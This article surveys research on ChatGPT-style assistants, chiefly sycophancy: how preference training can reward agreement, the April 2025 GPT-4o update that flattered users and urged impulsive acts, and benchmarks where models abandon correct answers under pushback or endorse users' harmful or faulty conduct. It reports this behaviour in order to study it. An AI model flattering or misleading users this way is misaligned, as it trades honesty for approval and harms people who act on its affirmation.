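# Sycophancy, limited personalisation and other shortcomings of ChatGPT-style assistants in everyday use

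## How chat assistants work and how their use is studied

A chat assistant is a general-purpose chatbot that runs on a large language model, a program trained on huge quantities of text to continue whatever text it receives. The best known are ChatGPT from OpenAI, Claude from Anthropic and Gemini from Google. A person types a request, called a prompt, and gets an answer in ordinary prose on almost any subject. In November 2026, Adam Fry, OpenAI's head of consumer products, said that ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users, according to IT之家's *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026).

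Users of these products repeatedly report the same few faults. Assistants agree too readily, even with people who are wrong, and their answers are not tailored to the person asking. A small change of wording can change the advice. Tasks with several steps go wrong partway through, and many people find the assistants' expressions of sympathy hollow. Most of these faults are related to how the software produces a reply. The reliability of each report depends on how it was collected.

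### From prompt to reply

*Ask ChatGPT* (Wang and Kantarcioglu, 2025), a review of the risks that chatbots pose to individual users, describes how a model produces a reply. In training, the model learns statistical patterns from text, most of it from the public internet. To write a reply, it computes how probable each possible next word is, draws one according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process until it draws a special marker for the end of the reply. Working systems use fragments of words as well as whole ones. Because each word is drawn by chance, the same prompt can produce different replies, so a single test of an assistant proves little.

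A model writes each reply from one long text, called its context, which usually contains much more than the latest prompt. It starts with the company's system prompt, which users normally never see and which gives standing instructions about tone, format and off-limits subjects. Custom instructions that the user has saved in the settings may follow, such as "keep it short" or "I teach ten-year-olds". A memory feature can add facts or summaries stored from past chats. The current conversation comes last, including the assistant's earlier replies, and ends with the new prompt.

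Chatting with an assistant does not change the underlying model, although the company may use conversations to train later models. If a user mentions a kidney condition in March and asks in a new chat in April what to cook for dinner, the condition can affect the reply only if the memory feature stored the remark and added it to the new chat's context. Products differ in what they store and when they retrieve it. Even when the remark is retrieved, the suggested recipe may be unsuitable, because a saved fact or instruction is more text in the context, which makes some replies more likely and others less likely but rules none out.

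### Preference training

A model trained only to predict text makes a poor assistant. It may well follow a question with three more questions, since a web page might do the same. Companies therefore add a stage called preference training, which pushes the model towards replies that people rate highly. In its standard form, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare two replies to the same prompt and mark the better one. A second model, the preference model, learns to imitate their choices by giving each reply a score. The assistant then produces many replies, the preference model scores them, and training adjusts the assistant to make high-scoring replies more probable.

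In the usual formulation, the chance that a rater prefers reply A to reply B depends only on the gap between their scores, *r*:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Two replies with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred, and a lead of one point raises the chance to about 73%. Fitting the preference model means finding the scores that make the raters' choices as likely as possible. The formula has no term for truth, so accuracy affects the scores only when raters recognise a false statement and mark it down. Wang and Kantarcioglu see this as the likely origin of sycophancy, the habit of putting what users seem to want to hear ahead of accuracy, because people and preference models both sometimes rate an agreeable reply above a correct one.

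A model can also act as the judge. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) describes a test of relationship advice in which Claude wrote two replies to each invented scenario. A separate copy of Claude then graded them against the company's written statement of how Claude should behave. Human judgement still enters this process, but earlier, through the written standard and the grading model.

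### What people use assistants for

The most detailed public figures come from OpenAI. *How People Use ChatGPT*, a September 2025 working paper by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, covers the consumer product from its launch in November 2022 to July 2025, by which time about a tenth of the world's adults had adopted it. OpenAI's summary, *How people are using ChatGPT*, describes an analysis of 1.5 million conversations. In about 49% of messages, users asked for information or advice. In 40% they asked ChatGPT to produce something, and in 11% they did neither, for instance when reflecting or playing. Around 70% of use was unrelated to work.

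OpenAI has since turned the exercise into a running series, and the latest release, *Signals individual data* (2026), covers messages from July 2024 to September 2026. Drawing on the spreadsheets, *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026) reports that practical guidance, which includes how-to advice, tutoring, ideas and health questions, made up 28.1% of requests in September 2026 and has been the largest category every month since March 2025. Writing had fallen to 21.4%, and programming, maths and data analysis together had dropped from 13.5% to 4.6%. Southern (2026), in *ChatGPT Data*, noted that looking things up accounts for about one message in five. The typical request is therefore closer to a question for a knowledgeable acquaintance than to an office task, and a good answer often depends on who is asking.

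Messages about relationships and personal reflection made up only 1.9% of the total in the 2025 study, according to the United Nations University digest *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. ChatGPT then had about 700 million weekly users and received about 2.5 billion messages a day, so 1.9% comes to more than 47 million a day. If one in a hundred replies to those messages were badly judged, there would be nearly half a million bad replies every day. If the share and the number of messages per person have held steady as the number of users has grown, people would now be sending around 80 million such messages a day.

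The 1.9% figure also excludes many emotionally loaded messages, because OpenAI's instructions to the classifier, the language model that sorts the messages, allow only one label per message. "My wife is mad at me, and I don't know what to do" counts as relationships, but a request to compose an apology to one's boss counts as writing. Tips for reducing stress count as health, and "I want you to be my AI girlfriend" counts as role-play.

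Other counts use different definitions. Anthropic took a million Claude conversations from March and April 2026, kept about 639,000 after filtering for unique users, and found that roughly 6% asked what the person should do in their own life. Of those, 12% concerned relationships, or about 0.7% of all conversations. An internal OpenAI document that an employee passed to the *New York Times* gives a much higher number. *15% of ChatGPT Chats Seek Life Advice, Internal OpenAI Document Reveals* (Faisal, 2026) reports the document's estimate that about 15% of ChatGPT conversations seek life advice, nearly half of them on interpersonal problems. That would be some 7% of conversations, well over three times the published share of messages. Part of the gap may come from counting whole conversations instead of single messages, and part from a looser definition of advice. OpenAI has not released the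 document, so outsiders cannot tell how much each contributes.

### Kinds of evidence

All of these figures come from conversation logs, which record what people really typed, on a scale no other method approaches. But OpenAI's series leaves out business accounts, under-18s and anyone who has opted out of having their data used for training. Software sorts the conversations, with some errors, and mostly only the companies hold the data. Logs also don't show what happens outside the conversation. Anthropic's researchers could see that 22% of people mentioned seeking support from friends, professionals or other sources, but not whether Claude had changed anyone's mind or whom people would have asked without it.

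Outsiders sometimes obtain chat logs in other ways, which can introduce selection bias. The *Washington Post* analysed 47,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had made public by creating shareable links. About 10% involved emotions, role-play or seeking social contact, according to a summary on Slashdot. In OpenAI's 2025 sample, relationships and role-play together made up 2.3% of messages. The two analyses use somewhat different categories and units, and people probably don't share a random selection of their chats.

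Surveys count people rather than messages. Newsday reported a poll by Elon University researchers in which 27% of Americans said they take personal, emotional or social queries to chatbots. This is compatible with 1.9% of messages, because someone who asks about a quarrel once a month and about recipes every evening counts in full in the poll but hardly at all in the logs. A survey can also cover every product at once and ask how people felt, but it cannot detect mistakes that nobody noticed. Wang and Kantarcioglu cite a survey in which 70% of users called ChatGPT helpful and 10% said that following its guidance had harmed them. The 10% leaves out everyone who took bad advice and never found out, and it may include some who blame the assistant for things that would have gone wrong anyway.

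Interviews are better for finding out why people do what they do, and for discovering behaviour that questionnaire writers would not have thought to ask about. The *New York Times* story behind the 15% figure follows a man in Manhattan who uses ChatGPT and Claude for much of his dating life and uploads transcripts of his dates for analysis. His case is useful because it shows that this happens, but one case, or even twenty, is not enough to estimate what percentage of people do it.

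Researchers also collect complaints from online forums, where people describe faults unprompted and in their own words, often including the reply they objected to. These posts show what annoys the people who write them, but not how common the annoyance is, because nobody knows how many users met the same behaviour and didn't mind or never noticed it. With 1.2 billion users, a fault that bothers one person in ten thousand still bothers 120,000 people, enough to keep complaints appearing on a forum for years. Forum evidence about use calls for the same caution. A 2025 *Harvard Business Review* article, based on posts from sites such as Reddit and Quora, ranked therapy and companionship as the top use of generative AI, which is hard to reconcile with the message data even after allowing for the narrow category.

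To learn whether an assistant changes what people think or do, researchers need a randomised experiment. They randomly assign people to different versions of the assistant, such as a flattering one and a blunt one. The groups should otherwise be alike, so a difference larger than chance would produce can be attributed to the assistant. But the conditions are artificial. Participants are often paid to spend a few minutes on a problem the researcher chose, and an effect measured the same day may disappear or grow within a month.

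A benchmark is a fixed set of prompts with a scoring rule, and it involves no users. Anyone can run it on many models and repeat it next year, so benchmarks give the cleanest comparison between models. But testers usually reach the model through the interface for software developers, without the consumer app's system prompt or any user's stored memories, so the app may behave differently. The choice of prompts also affects the results. Anthropic tested new models by feeding them parts of real conversations in which older versions had already been sycophantic, since a model tends to stay consistent with what came before. This is a sensible way to find weaknesses, but it will produce a higher failure rate than ordinary users encounter.

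### Version, tier and date

"ChatGPT" and "Claude" are product names, and the models behind them change every few months. On Anthropic's test, Claude Opus 4.7 gave sycophantic relationship advice at half the rate of its predecessor, Opus 4.6, so a percentage reported for "Claude" without a version could be wrong by a factor of two. Anthropic had trained the newer model on relationship scenarios, but many other things changed at the same time, so the comparison can't show whether that training caused the drop, and Anthropic doesn't claim that it did.

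Free and paying users often get different models and usage limits, and they also ask for different things. Rijo (2026), in *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot*, reports that about three-quarters of requests on the Free plan in September 2026 were unrelated to work, compared with 57.6% on Go, a cheap paid plan. A study that recruits paying subscribers may therefore not reflect which models free users get or what they use them for.

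Dates also matter because the measurements change. The 2025 paper put non-work use above 70% by June of that year, while OpenAI's newest series puts it at 67.8% in September 2026. Comparing the two figures doesn't show that personal use fell, because OpenAI enlarged its monthly sample from 300,000 messages to a million and restated the earlier months. Within the restated series, non-work use rose from 48.4% in July 2024. Academic studies are often published a year or more after their data were collected. An experiment that appears in 2026 may describe a model that its maker has already withdrawn, and findings from 2023 or 2024 almost always do.

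## What users complain about and how they try to repair an answer

In *Understanding Users’ Dissatisfaction with ChatGPT Responses*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024) asked 107 people to review a month of their own ChatGPT conversations and pick out replies that had disappointed them. Participants submitted 307 conversations containing 511 unsatisfactory replies. The model they used is long out of date, but researchers were still using the data in November 2026, and the study's categories are a useful baseline for later studies.

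### Seven kinds of complaint

Kim and colleagues read 59 papers on the limits of language models, listed 19 specific faults, or codes, and sorted them into seven groups. Participants ticked one or more groups for each bad reply and rated their annoyance from 1 to 10. The researchers then dropped conversations that participants barely remembered, had started for fun, or had held with any model other than GPT-3.5, which ran ChatGPT at its launch. That left 377 replies from 94 people.

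| Complaint | Share of complaints | Mean severity (1–10) |
|---|---|---|
| Misread intent, instructions or context | 32.2% | 5.56 |
| Generic, unoriginal or thin content | 20.5% | 5.09 |
| Format or attitude, such as length and tone | 20.3% | 6.14 |
| Inaccurate or inconsistent information | 15.9% | 6.52 |
| Unclear reasoning or criteria | 5.2% | 4.81 |
| Refusal to answer | 5.2% | 6.37 |
| Unlawful, harmful or biased content | 0.8% | 6.25 |

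Misread intent was clearly the most common complaint, partly because the category is so broad. It covers ignored instructions and missed context as well as misunderstanding, and people often ticked it together with something else. The average participant ticked it for 47% of their bad replies. Generic content (107 ticks) and poor format (106) were effectively tied.

Inaccuracy ranks fourth in frequency but first in severity. Most of the differences in severity are small, though, and the score for harmful content is based on four complaints. Kim and colleagues report a statistically significant difference in severity only between inaccuracy and generic content. The data therefore support the claim that people minded false information more than generic information, but not a full ranking of all seven categories.

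Sycophancy is one of the 19 codes and appears in two categories. It counts as inaccuracy because a model may abandon a correct answer to agree with the user, and as a fault of attitude because the manner can annoy users. Weak reasoning appears only under inaccuracy. Participants ticked categories rather than codes, so nobody can tell from the published totals how many complaints concerned sycophancy or weak reasoning. Even a separate box for sycophancy would probably have undercounted it, since people who enjoy being agreed with have no reason to complain.

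The data also cannot show how often ChatGPT disappointed people, because participants were paid £6 for submitting at least two conversations with a bad reply in each, and another 75p for each further bad reply in a conversation. While searching their histories, they saw descriptions of the seven categories, which may have reminded them of some faults more than others.

### Four ways to repair a reply

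For each bad reply, participants identified any later prompt where they had tried to fix the problem and rated how well it worked, again from 1 to 10. Kim and colleagues found 13 tactics and sorted them into four groups.

Users most often tried to repair an answer by spelling out their intent. Such prompts made up 58.6% of repair attempts and had the highest average rating, 6.04. Someone who dislikes a dinner suggestion might ask for a healthy dinner with tomatoes, or mention that a guest is coming. Those that set conditions on format, such as "make it shorter", averaged 6.45. Only 12 prompts changed the task, and they averaged 5.17. Two of those broke the task into smaller steps and averaged 8, which is promising, but two prompts are far too few to rely on.

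Pointing out an error, supplying the right answer or asking "are you sure?" had an average score of 4.19. Repeating the request averaged 4.04, though one-word repeats such as "more" or "another" averaged only 3.06. Two prompts that only added emphasis, for example with capital letters, got the lowest possible score. None of the 13 tactics is a remedy for flattery.

The order makes sense because a prompt that spells out the request gives the model details it lacked, whereas a repeated prompt adds almost nothing new. But the ratings don't prove that spelling things out is the best response to every problem, because users chose their tactics to suit the complaint. They mostly tried correcting errors when the information was wrong, and those problems may have been harder to fix, since complaining doesn't supply a fact the model lacks.

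Users didn't try to fix about a third (34%) of the bad replies. The average per person is 47%, so people who submitted fewer bad replies must have given up more often. Users often quit after a refusal, after harmful content, or when they couldn't follow the reasoning behind an answer. One wrote that they were "not looking forward to explaining myself any further than my original prompt".

Kim and colleagues report that 28% of problems were solved and 72% stayed unresolved, but their other figures give 38% and 62%. Users tried to solve the problem in 66% of cases and succeeded in 58% of those. Multiplying 66% by the 42% of attempts that failed gives 28%, so the researchers may have swapped successes and failures at the last step.

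The paper's other figures are more consistent with the higher success rate. Spelling out one's intent worked 67% of the time, which would account for about 39 successes in every 100 repair attempts. If only 42 attempts in 100 had worked overall, all the other tactics combined would have produced just three successes. But pointing out errors worked 43% of the time, which alone would add about ten. Most likely, then, users solved 38% of problems, tried and failed to solve 28%, and didn't try to solve the other 34%. The abstract's 72% failure rate "even when using tactics" overstates failure further.

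In Kim and colleagues' results, inaccuracy made up 11.8% of complaints from people who rated their own knowledge of language models as low and 17.4% from those who rated it as high. Their abstract states the reverse, which is its second slip. The less knowledgeable group complained more about generic content (27.0% against 17.7%) and refusals (8.6% against 3.9%). Kim and colleagues suggest that these users expected too much creativity from ChatGPT. These users may also have missed more of its errors, so their lower share of complaints about accuracy may not mean that they received more accurate answers.

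The less knowledgeable group also repeated prompts more often, in 14.5% of cases against 6.1%, but benefited much less from doing so, with an average rating of 2.37 against 5.06. Kim and colleagues report that this group solved 23.5% of its problems and the more knowledgeable group 29%. If those two figures contain the same swap as the overall figure, the corrected rates would be roughly 38% and 40%, and knowing more about language models would have made little difference to the share of problems solved.

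### What older chat logs add

The problems people recall later may differ from the ones they object to on the spot. *WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) looked for objections in WildChat, a public collection of about a million ChatGPT conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its users received free access in exchange for letting researchers publish their chats. GPT-4 checked each user message for nine signs of dissatisfaction: negative feedback, requests for revision, factual errors, unrealistic expectations, lack of engagement, being ignored, lower quality, insufficient detail and style.

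Of 148,715 conversations with more than one exchange, 13,582 (about 9%) contained at least one sign of dissatisfaction, while under 4% contained a sign of satisfaction. Human annotators who sorted the complaints found mostly requests for revision and factual errors, and few complaints about style. This seems to differ from the ranking in which misread intent came first, but a request for revision doesn't reveal the reason for it, and users whose intent ChatGPT had misread would often make one.

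Direct observation produces yet another ranking of problems. In *LLMs are Imperfect, Then What?*, Tie, Yao and colleagues (2024) watched 22 students think aloud as they built a web page with ChatGPT-4. They judged that ChatGPT had failed in 46 of 138 cases. In 41% of the failures the answer was incomplete, and in 39% it was overwhelming, meaning a mass of text with too little explanation or order. Only 6% involved errors or bugs. The students had little experience of web development and often pasted in the whole assignment, which helps to explain why so many answers were incomplete or overwhelming.

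### Dissatisfaction that users keep to themselves

The 9% in WildChat is a minimum because it leaves out annoyed users who said nothing. The most direct evidence on them is still the old finding that people made no attempt at repair after 34% of the replies they later marked as bad. The share of bad replies that drew no complaint may be higher than 34%, since a user who types "another" is trying to repair the answer without complaining about it.

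For *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 assess 100,000 English conversations from WildChat. The model marked 62,557 of them as failures of some kind, and in 79% of those the user gave no sign that anything had gone wrong. That 79% includes people who accepted a wrong answer and left happy, so it doesn't measure how many users were dissatisfied but didn't say so.

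The silent share also includes many users who had little chance to object, since some 63% of the sampled conversations consist of one prompt and one reply. In longer conversations, the silent share falls to 50%. The most common pattern among the failures, which Potts and Sudhof call the walkaway, is a conversation that stops with the user's goal apparently unmet. But people also stop typing once they have what they need, and the two endings can look identical in a transcript.

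The labels are also uncertain. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 agreed on 94% of labels when they worked from the same summary of warning signs, but on only 86% when they read the conversations directly. Potts and Sudhof don't report how often the models agreed with human judges. Their work is good evidence that counting complaints misses many failures, but it cannot show how many users were privately annoyed.

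*Beyond Fluent Responses* (Saito, Numaya and colleagues, November 2026) tested whether software could detect the annoyance from what people type next, using the English conversations from the 2024 dataset. Of the 824 user messages, 17.8% came straight after a reply that the user had marked as unsatisfactory. People had submitted these conversations precisely because they contained a bad reply, so the percentage does not measure the rate of hidden dissatisfaction.

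Each detection method ranked the messages from most to least likely to follow a bad reply. The researchers scored each ranking by how close to the top it placed the messages that did follow a bad reply. A random order would score about 17.8% and a perfect one 100%. GPT-5.1, given only the user's message, scored about 26%, and the best method scored 33%. That 33% may be too high, because messages from the same conversation could appear in both the training and the test data.

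The examples in Saito and colleagues show why it is hard to detect dissatisfaction from a user's next message. One user who had asked for an Instagram bio replied "SHORTER". Another, given ten unusual uses for a brick, asked for "5 more". Both had marked the preceding reply as unsatisfactory, but a contented user could have typed either message. Comparing a message with the user's previous one helped some methods in English, because a sudden change of style can be a clue, but it brought no consistent benefit in much smaller samples of Polish, Spanish and Japanese. The test also excludes anyone who left without typing again, because there is no next message to examine.

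This silence matters for training as well as for research. Shi and colleagues used the complaints they found to build preference-training data, pairing each reply that drew a complaint with a better one. They acknowledge that users comment more often when they are dissatisfied, which skews the sample. As with raters' comparisons, this method doesn't penalise errors that nobody notices.

### Has the ranking changed?

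The closest recent comparison is *MonitrLLM*, a small pilot by Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues (2026). For two weeks, students at a university in the northeastern United States used ChatGPT as usual and reported conversations through a browser extension, saying what they had wanted and how it had gone. The researchers do not name the model version. They analysed 194 conversations from 25 students and counted a failure only if the student's note or rating indicated one.

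The average rating was 4.19 out of 5, yet 23% of the conversations failed. Misinterpretation caused 15 of the 45 failures (33%). In 11, the student was dissatisfied for no identifiable reason, in 10, repeated attempts never produced a usable answer, and 7 (16%) involved factual errors. One failure involved a refusal or a missing capability, and one involved inadequate sources.

Misread intent and inaccuracy have almost exactly the same shares as in the 2024 study, but the match is partly luck. With only 45 failures, the true share for misread intent could plausibly be anywhere from a fifth to a half. Participants in the 2024 study could also tick several categories for each reply, whereas Ojewale and colleagues gave each failed conversation one main cause. They classed as "unspecified" some complaints that would have fitted the older categories of generic content and format, including those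 of a student who found the ideas "really generic" and another whose text "still sounded very AI". Misread intent probably remains the most common complaint, but the order of the others is unsettled.

The results for severity were different. Conversations with factual errors were rated 3.57 on average, clearly better than the 2.80 for misinterpretation. Ojewale and colleagues suggest that users had noticed only some of the errors. One student rated a long conversation 4 out of 5 while noting that about 10% of the content was inaccurate. The scales also measure different things, since a person can be furious about one false statement and still find the whole conversation useful.

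Among the students' conversations, 30% of those with follow-up prompts failed, compared with 12% of those with a single prompt. *Decoding Human-LLM Collaboration in Coding* (2025) describes a similar pattern in programming, where satisfaction falls as conversations lengthen and turn to fixing errors. The extra messages may not cause the failures, since people have more reason to keep typing after a poor first answer than after a good one.

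Outright failures have probably become much rarer. Potts and Sudhof took 2,000 single prompts from WildChat and had four newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, answer them again. The failure rate, as judged by Claude Opus 4.6, fell from 41.7% to under 10%. Most of the remaining failures were again classed as invisible, but we can't tell from this whether users would have complained, because no user read the new replies.

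Excessive length is the complaint most likely to have become more common. In the same test, the share of replies that gave more than the prompt asked for rose from 17.2% with the old models to 27.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.6. This is weak evidence because the AI judges barely agreed on which replies did this (they scored 0.10, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement). *Putting HUMANS first* (2026), which appears to concern voice assistants, offers some support from people's own feedback. Of 621 cases of dissatisfaction, 23.7% involved failure to carry out the task, 17.2% overly long replies and 13.2% misunderstood intent. However, listeners can't skim a spoken answer, so length may bother them more than it bothers readers.

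## Why assistants agree too readily, and how agreement is measured

Counting complaints underestimates how common sycophancy is, so researchers test for it directly. They give a model prompts where a reply that pleases someone would be inaccurate or show poor judgement, and count how often the model gives that kind of reply.

### Five forms of sycophancy

The simplest form of sycophancy is adopting an opinion the user has stated. For example, a prompt might describe a conservative voter and then ask whether government should be larger or smaller, and the model gives the answer that fits the description.

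A model can also abandon a correct answer when challenged. For example, it may solve a sum correctly, then apologise and change its answer when the user writes "I think it's 14". *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites an early test by Laban and colleagues in which ten models, all now obsolete, reversed an average of 46% of their answers when asked only "are you sure?"

A third form is overpraising work, such as calling a beginner's first short story ready for a publisher. Assistants also affirm conduct that deserves criticism. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who left bags of rubbish on a tree branch because a park had no bins. GPT-4o called their intention to clean up commendable.

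Accepting a faulty premise is harder to spot. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks whether it is wrong to resent a best friend for staying close to the user's ex-boyfriend. DeepSeek's reply treated the friend as breaking a rule of friendship, which was the point in dispute. Researchers call this social sycophancy, meaning excessive affirmation of the user's actions, perspective or self-image, even where no factual claim is at stake.

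A model that gives in to one kind of pressure may resist another. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, had eleven models judge 240 short moral stories and then pushed back in different ways. They compared each result with the same conversation without the pushback, since models sometimes change their answers anyway. When the user stated the opposite opinion fairly confidently, GPT-5-mini changed its verdict 38 percentage points more often, but a mild challenge that named no alternative added only 5 points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed the reverse pattern, with 3 points for the opinion and 15 for the challenge. The models' rankings under the two kinds of pressure were almost unrelated. Some changed answers are improvements. On arithmetic problems, one model reworked the sum under pressure and corrected itself, while another gave up correct answers without showing any new working.

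### How training can reward agreement

Two early papers established the usual explanation. According to Klem and Peters, *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez and colleagues, 2022) found that some models matched the user's views in more than 90% of cases and that larger models did so more often. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found sycophancy in all five assistants tested and looked for its source in the data used for preference training. Raters were more likely to prefer a reply that matched the user's views, sometimes even over a correct one.

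A small bias among raters can have a large effect on the model. Suppose two replies differ only in that one agrees with the user, and raters choose that one 55% of the time. Under the formula for preference models given earlier, the agreeable reply gets a score 0.2 higher. In training, a penalty of strength β then limits how far the model moves from its starting behaviour. In the standard version, the odds of the agreeable reply change as follows:

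new odds = old odds × e^(score gap / β)

If β is 0.1, the odds rise about sevenfold, and a model that used to agree in 20% of such cases now agrees in 65%. These numbers are invented, but Shapira and colleagues (2026) derive the general condition in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. To a first approximation, agreement increases if the agreeing replies a model already produces score higher on average than its other replies. Such gaps were common in their computational experiments and shifted behaviour in every set-up.

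*From Preference Data to Personalization*, a 2026 Meta study by Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, examined bias towards agreement in three collections of human ratings, in which raters chose between two replies. The replies were often equally agreeable. Where they differed, the published shares imply that raters chose the more agreeable one about 59% of the time in two collections and 52% in the third. Much of this was reasonable, because the user was right. But in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on replies, voters also favoured agreement with moral claims that the researchers' grading model had marked as invalid. In Community Alignment, which recruited raters in five countries to capture diverse values, raters slightly disfavoured agreement with such claims. The bias therefore depends on who does the rating and what they think their task is. Even a preference for justified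 agreement could cause trouble, because a model may learn to agree without learning when agreement is justified.

AI judges can introduce a similar bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model using judges told to reward values such as supportiveness and empathy. It agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than a model whose judges' instructions played down those values. The researchers had picked values likely to have this effect. When values were chosen at random, some increased inappropriate agreement and others reduced it.

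Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) present the strongest challenge to the usual explanation, that preference training causes sycophancy, in *Don't Blame The Preferences*. They tested three small open models, OLMo 3, Tülu 3 and SmolLM3, whose makers had released a copy from each stage of training. Before preference training, developers usually put a model through supervised fine-tuning, which teaches it to imitate example replies. By the end of fine-tuning, the models had already reached at least 92% of their later scores across three sycophancy tests. On a test of social sycophancy, Tülu 3 rose from 47.5% to 74.5% during fine-tuning, then fell to 73.7% after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average.

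Raters' tastes may still have reached the small models indirectly, because other AI models wrote many of the example replies, and those models had been through preference training themselves. Results also differ between studies. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites a test of 17 models in which alignment training, the broader term for this kind of tuning, amplified sycophancy. Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, followed 30 lines of open models through 741 saved versions. They found that the questions on which a model gave way before fine-tuning did little to predict where the released version would do so. Preference training is probably one cause among several, and its importance varies from model to model.

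### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case in a consumer product involved GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT. OpenAI explained it in two posts in the same week, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and the more detailed *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company began releasing an update to the model on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time.

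By Sunday, early usage and feedback had convinced OpenAI that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of feedback, memory and newer data. Each had looked beneficial on its own. One of them added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward signal in training. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company thought the ratings had probably made the sycophancy worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable replies.

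OpenAI had tested the update before release. Its standard test sets gave generally good results, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they did not explicitly flag sycophancy, because some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. No test in the release process specifically measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update on the basis of the positive results and later called that the wrong decision. The user trial was a weak safeguard because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that the company had just added to training. If people like flattery, a model trained on those ratings can become more flattering and still do well in the trial.

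In its first post, OpenAI promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, adjust its training and system prompts, and let users choose between several personalities. In the second, it said it would change its release process by adding tests for sycophancy, taking hands-on testing more seriously and sometimes letting volunteers try a model early. It also promised to block a release over issues such as deception, unreliability or personality, even when the user trials looked good, and to announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations.

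OpenAI is describing its own mistake here, and because it made several changes at once, outsiders can't tell how much the thumbs ratings contributed. Still, GPT-4o became noticeably more sycophantic after one update and returned to its earlier behaviour when OpenAI withdrew it. Later training can evidently have a large effect on sycophancy, even if preference training had little effect in the small open models.

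### The action endorsement rate

The most widely cited figures on social sycophancy come from *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which was first a preprint and then published in *Science* in March 2026. The researchers measured how common sycophantic replies are with the action endorsement rate, which is the share of replies that affirm a user's action, out of all replies that clearly either affirm it or do not. They also ran experiments on how such replies affect people.

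Cheng and colleagues used GPT-4o to sort assistants' replies, then calculated the share that affirmed what the user did, leaving out unclear or neutral replies. If 60 of 100 replies affirm the user's action, 20 do not and 20 are neutral, the rate is 60/80, or 75%. They left out the unclear replies because people could not classify them reliably. Two human checkers agreed on 84% of the replies that clearly took a position, but on only 49% when they also had to separate implicit approval from neutrality.

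The study tested 11 models using 11,587 items between March and August 2025. The models included GPT-5, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 1.5 Flash, so the results describe an earlier generation.

| Items | Number | Average rate, models | Rate, people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests for personal advice | 3,027 | about 87% | 39% |
| Reddit posts whose author was judged at fault | 2,000 | 51% | 0% by design |
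| Statements describing harmful acts | 6,560 | 47% | not measured |

The paper's headline claim is that models affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans". This means percentage points, not per cent. An increase of 49 per cent on the human rate of 39% would give 58%, but even the lowest-scoring model reached 77%. The preprint's figures for individual models average about 87%, roughly 48 points above the human rate and more than twice as high. (The two versions of the paper variously give the gap as 47, 48, 49 or 50.)

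The 47% for harmful acts is a share of clear replies only, and most replies to those statements were not clear enough to count. GPT-5's rate of 57%, for example, comes from 502 clear replies out of 6,421. The model explicitly endorsed the act in 284 cases, or 4% of all its replies. Across all 11 models, the preprint's counts put explicit endorsement at about 10% of all replies. That is a minimum, since the excluded replies include some that helped the user without commenting on the act.

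The gap on personal advice is more robust. People explicitly endorsed the user's action in about 12% of all their replies, and GPT-5 did so in about 39%. Nine of the 11 models were clearly above the human figure on this stricter count.

### Is Reddit a fair yardstick?

The 51% figure comes from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and readers vote on who was at fault. Cheng and colleagues selected 2,000 posts where the top comment, which they used to represent the community's view, blamed the poster. The human rate is 0% because of this selection. An individual reader who judged the same posts would surely side with some of the posters.

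The forum's users may also be harsher than most people, and they hear only one side. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the forum's verdicts may reflect the norms of a particular population, although they got similar results when paid online workers did the judging. The human figure for personal advice comes from popular Reddit replies and professional columnists, who may also be blunter than a friend. Reddit verdicts are reasonable for finding posts where criticism is probably due, but they don't establish that the model was wrong in any single case.

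One way to rely less on the verdicts is to tell the model the same story from each side, in separate prompts. *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) includes this test in a benchmark built around the sociological idea of "face", the image of themselves that people want to keep up in front of others. In one pair of prompts that Klem and Peters quote, a 15-year-old is angry that their mother went out for drinks without making dinner, and then the mother describes the same evening. The model told each of them that they were not at fault. Across 11 models, this happened in 48% of conflicts, according to the summary in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*. Some of these answers may be fair, since a quarrel can have no guilty party, but 48% seems too high for that to explain all of them.

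ELEPHANT also counts replies that validate the user's feelings, soften criticism or accept the user's framing. These scores are harder to interpret. In the 2025 version, models offered emotional validation in 76% of cases, compared with 22% for people, but comforting someone who is upset is often the right thing to do.

### The Social Sycophancy Scale

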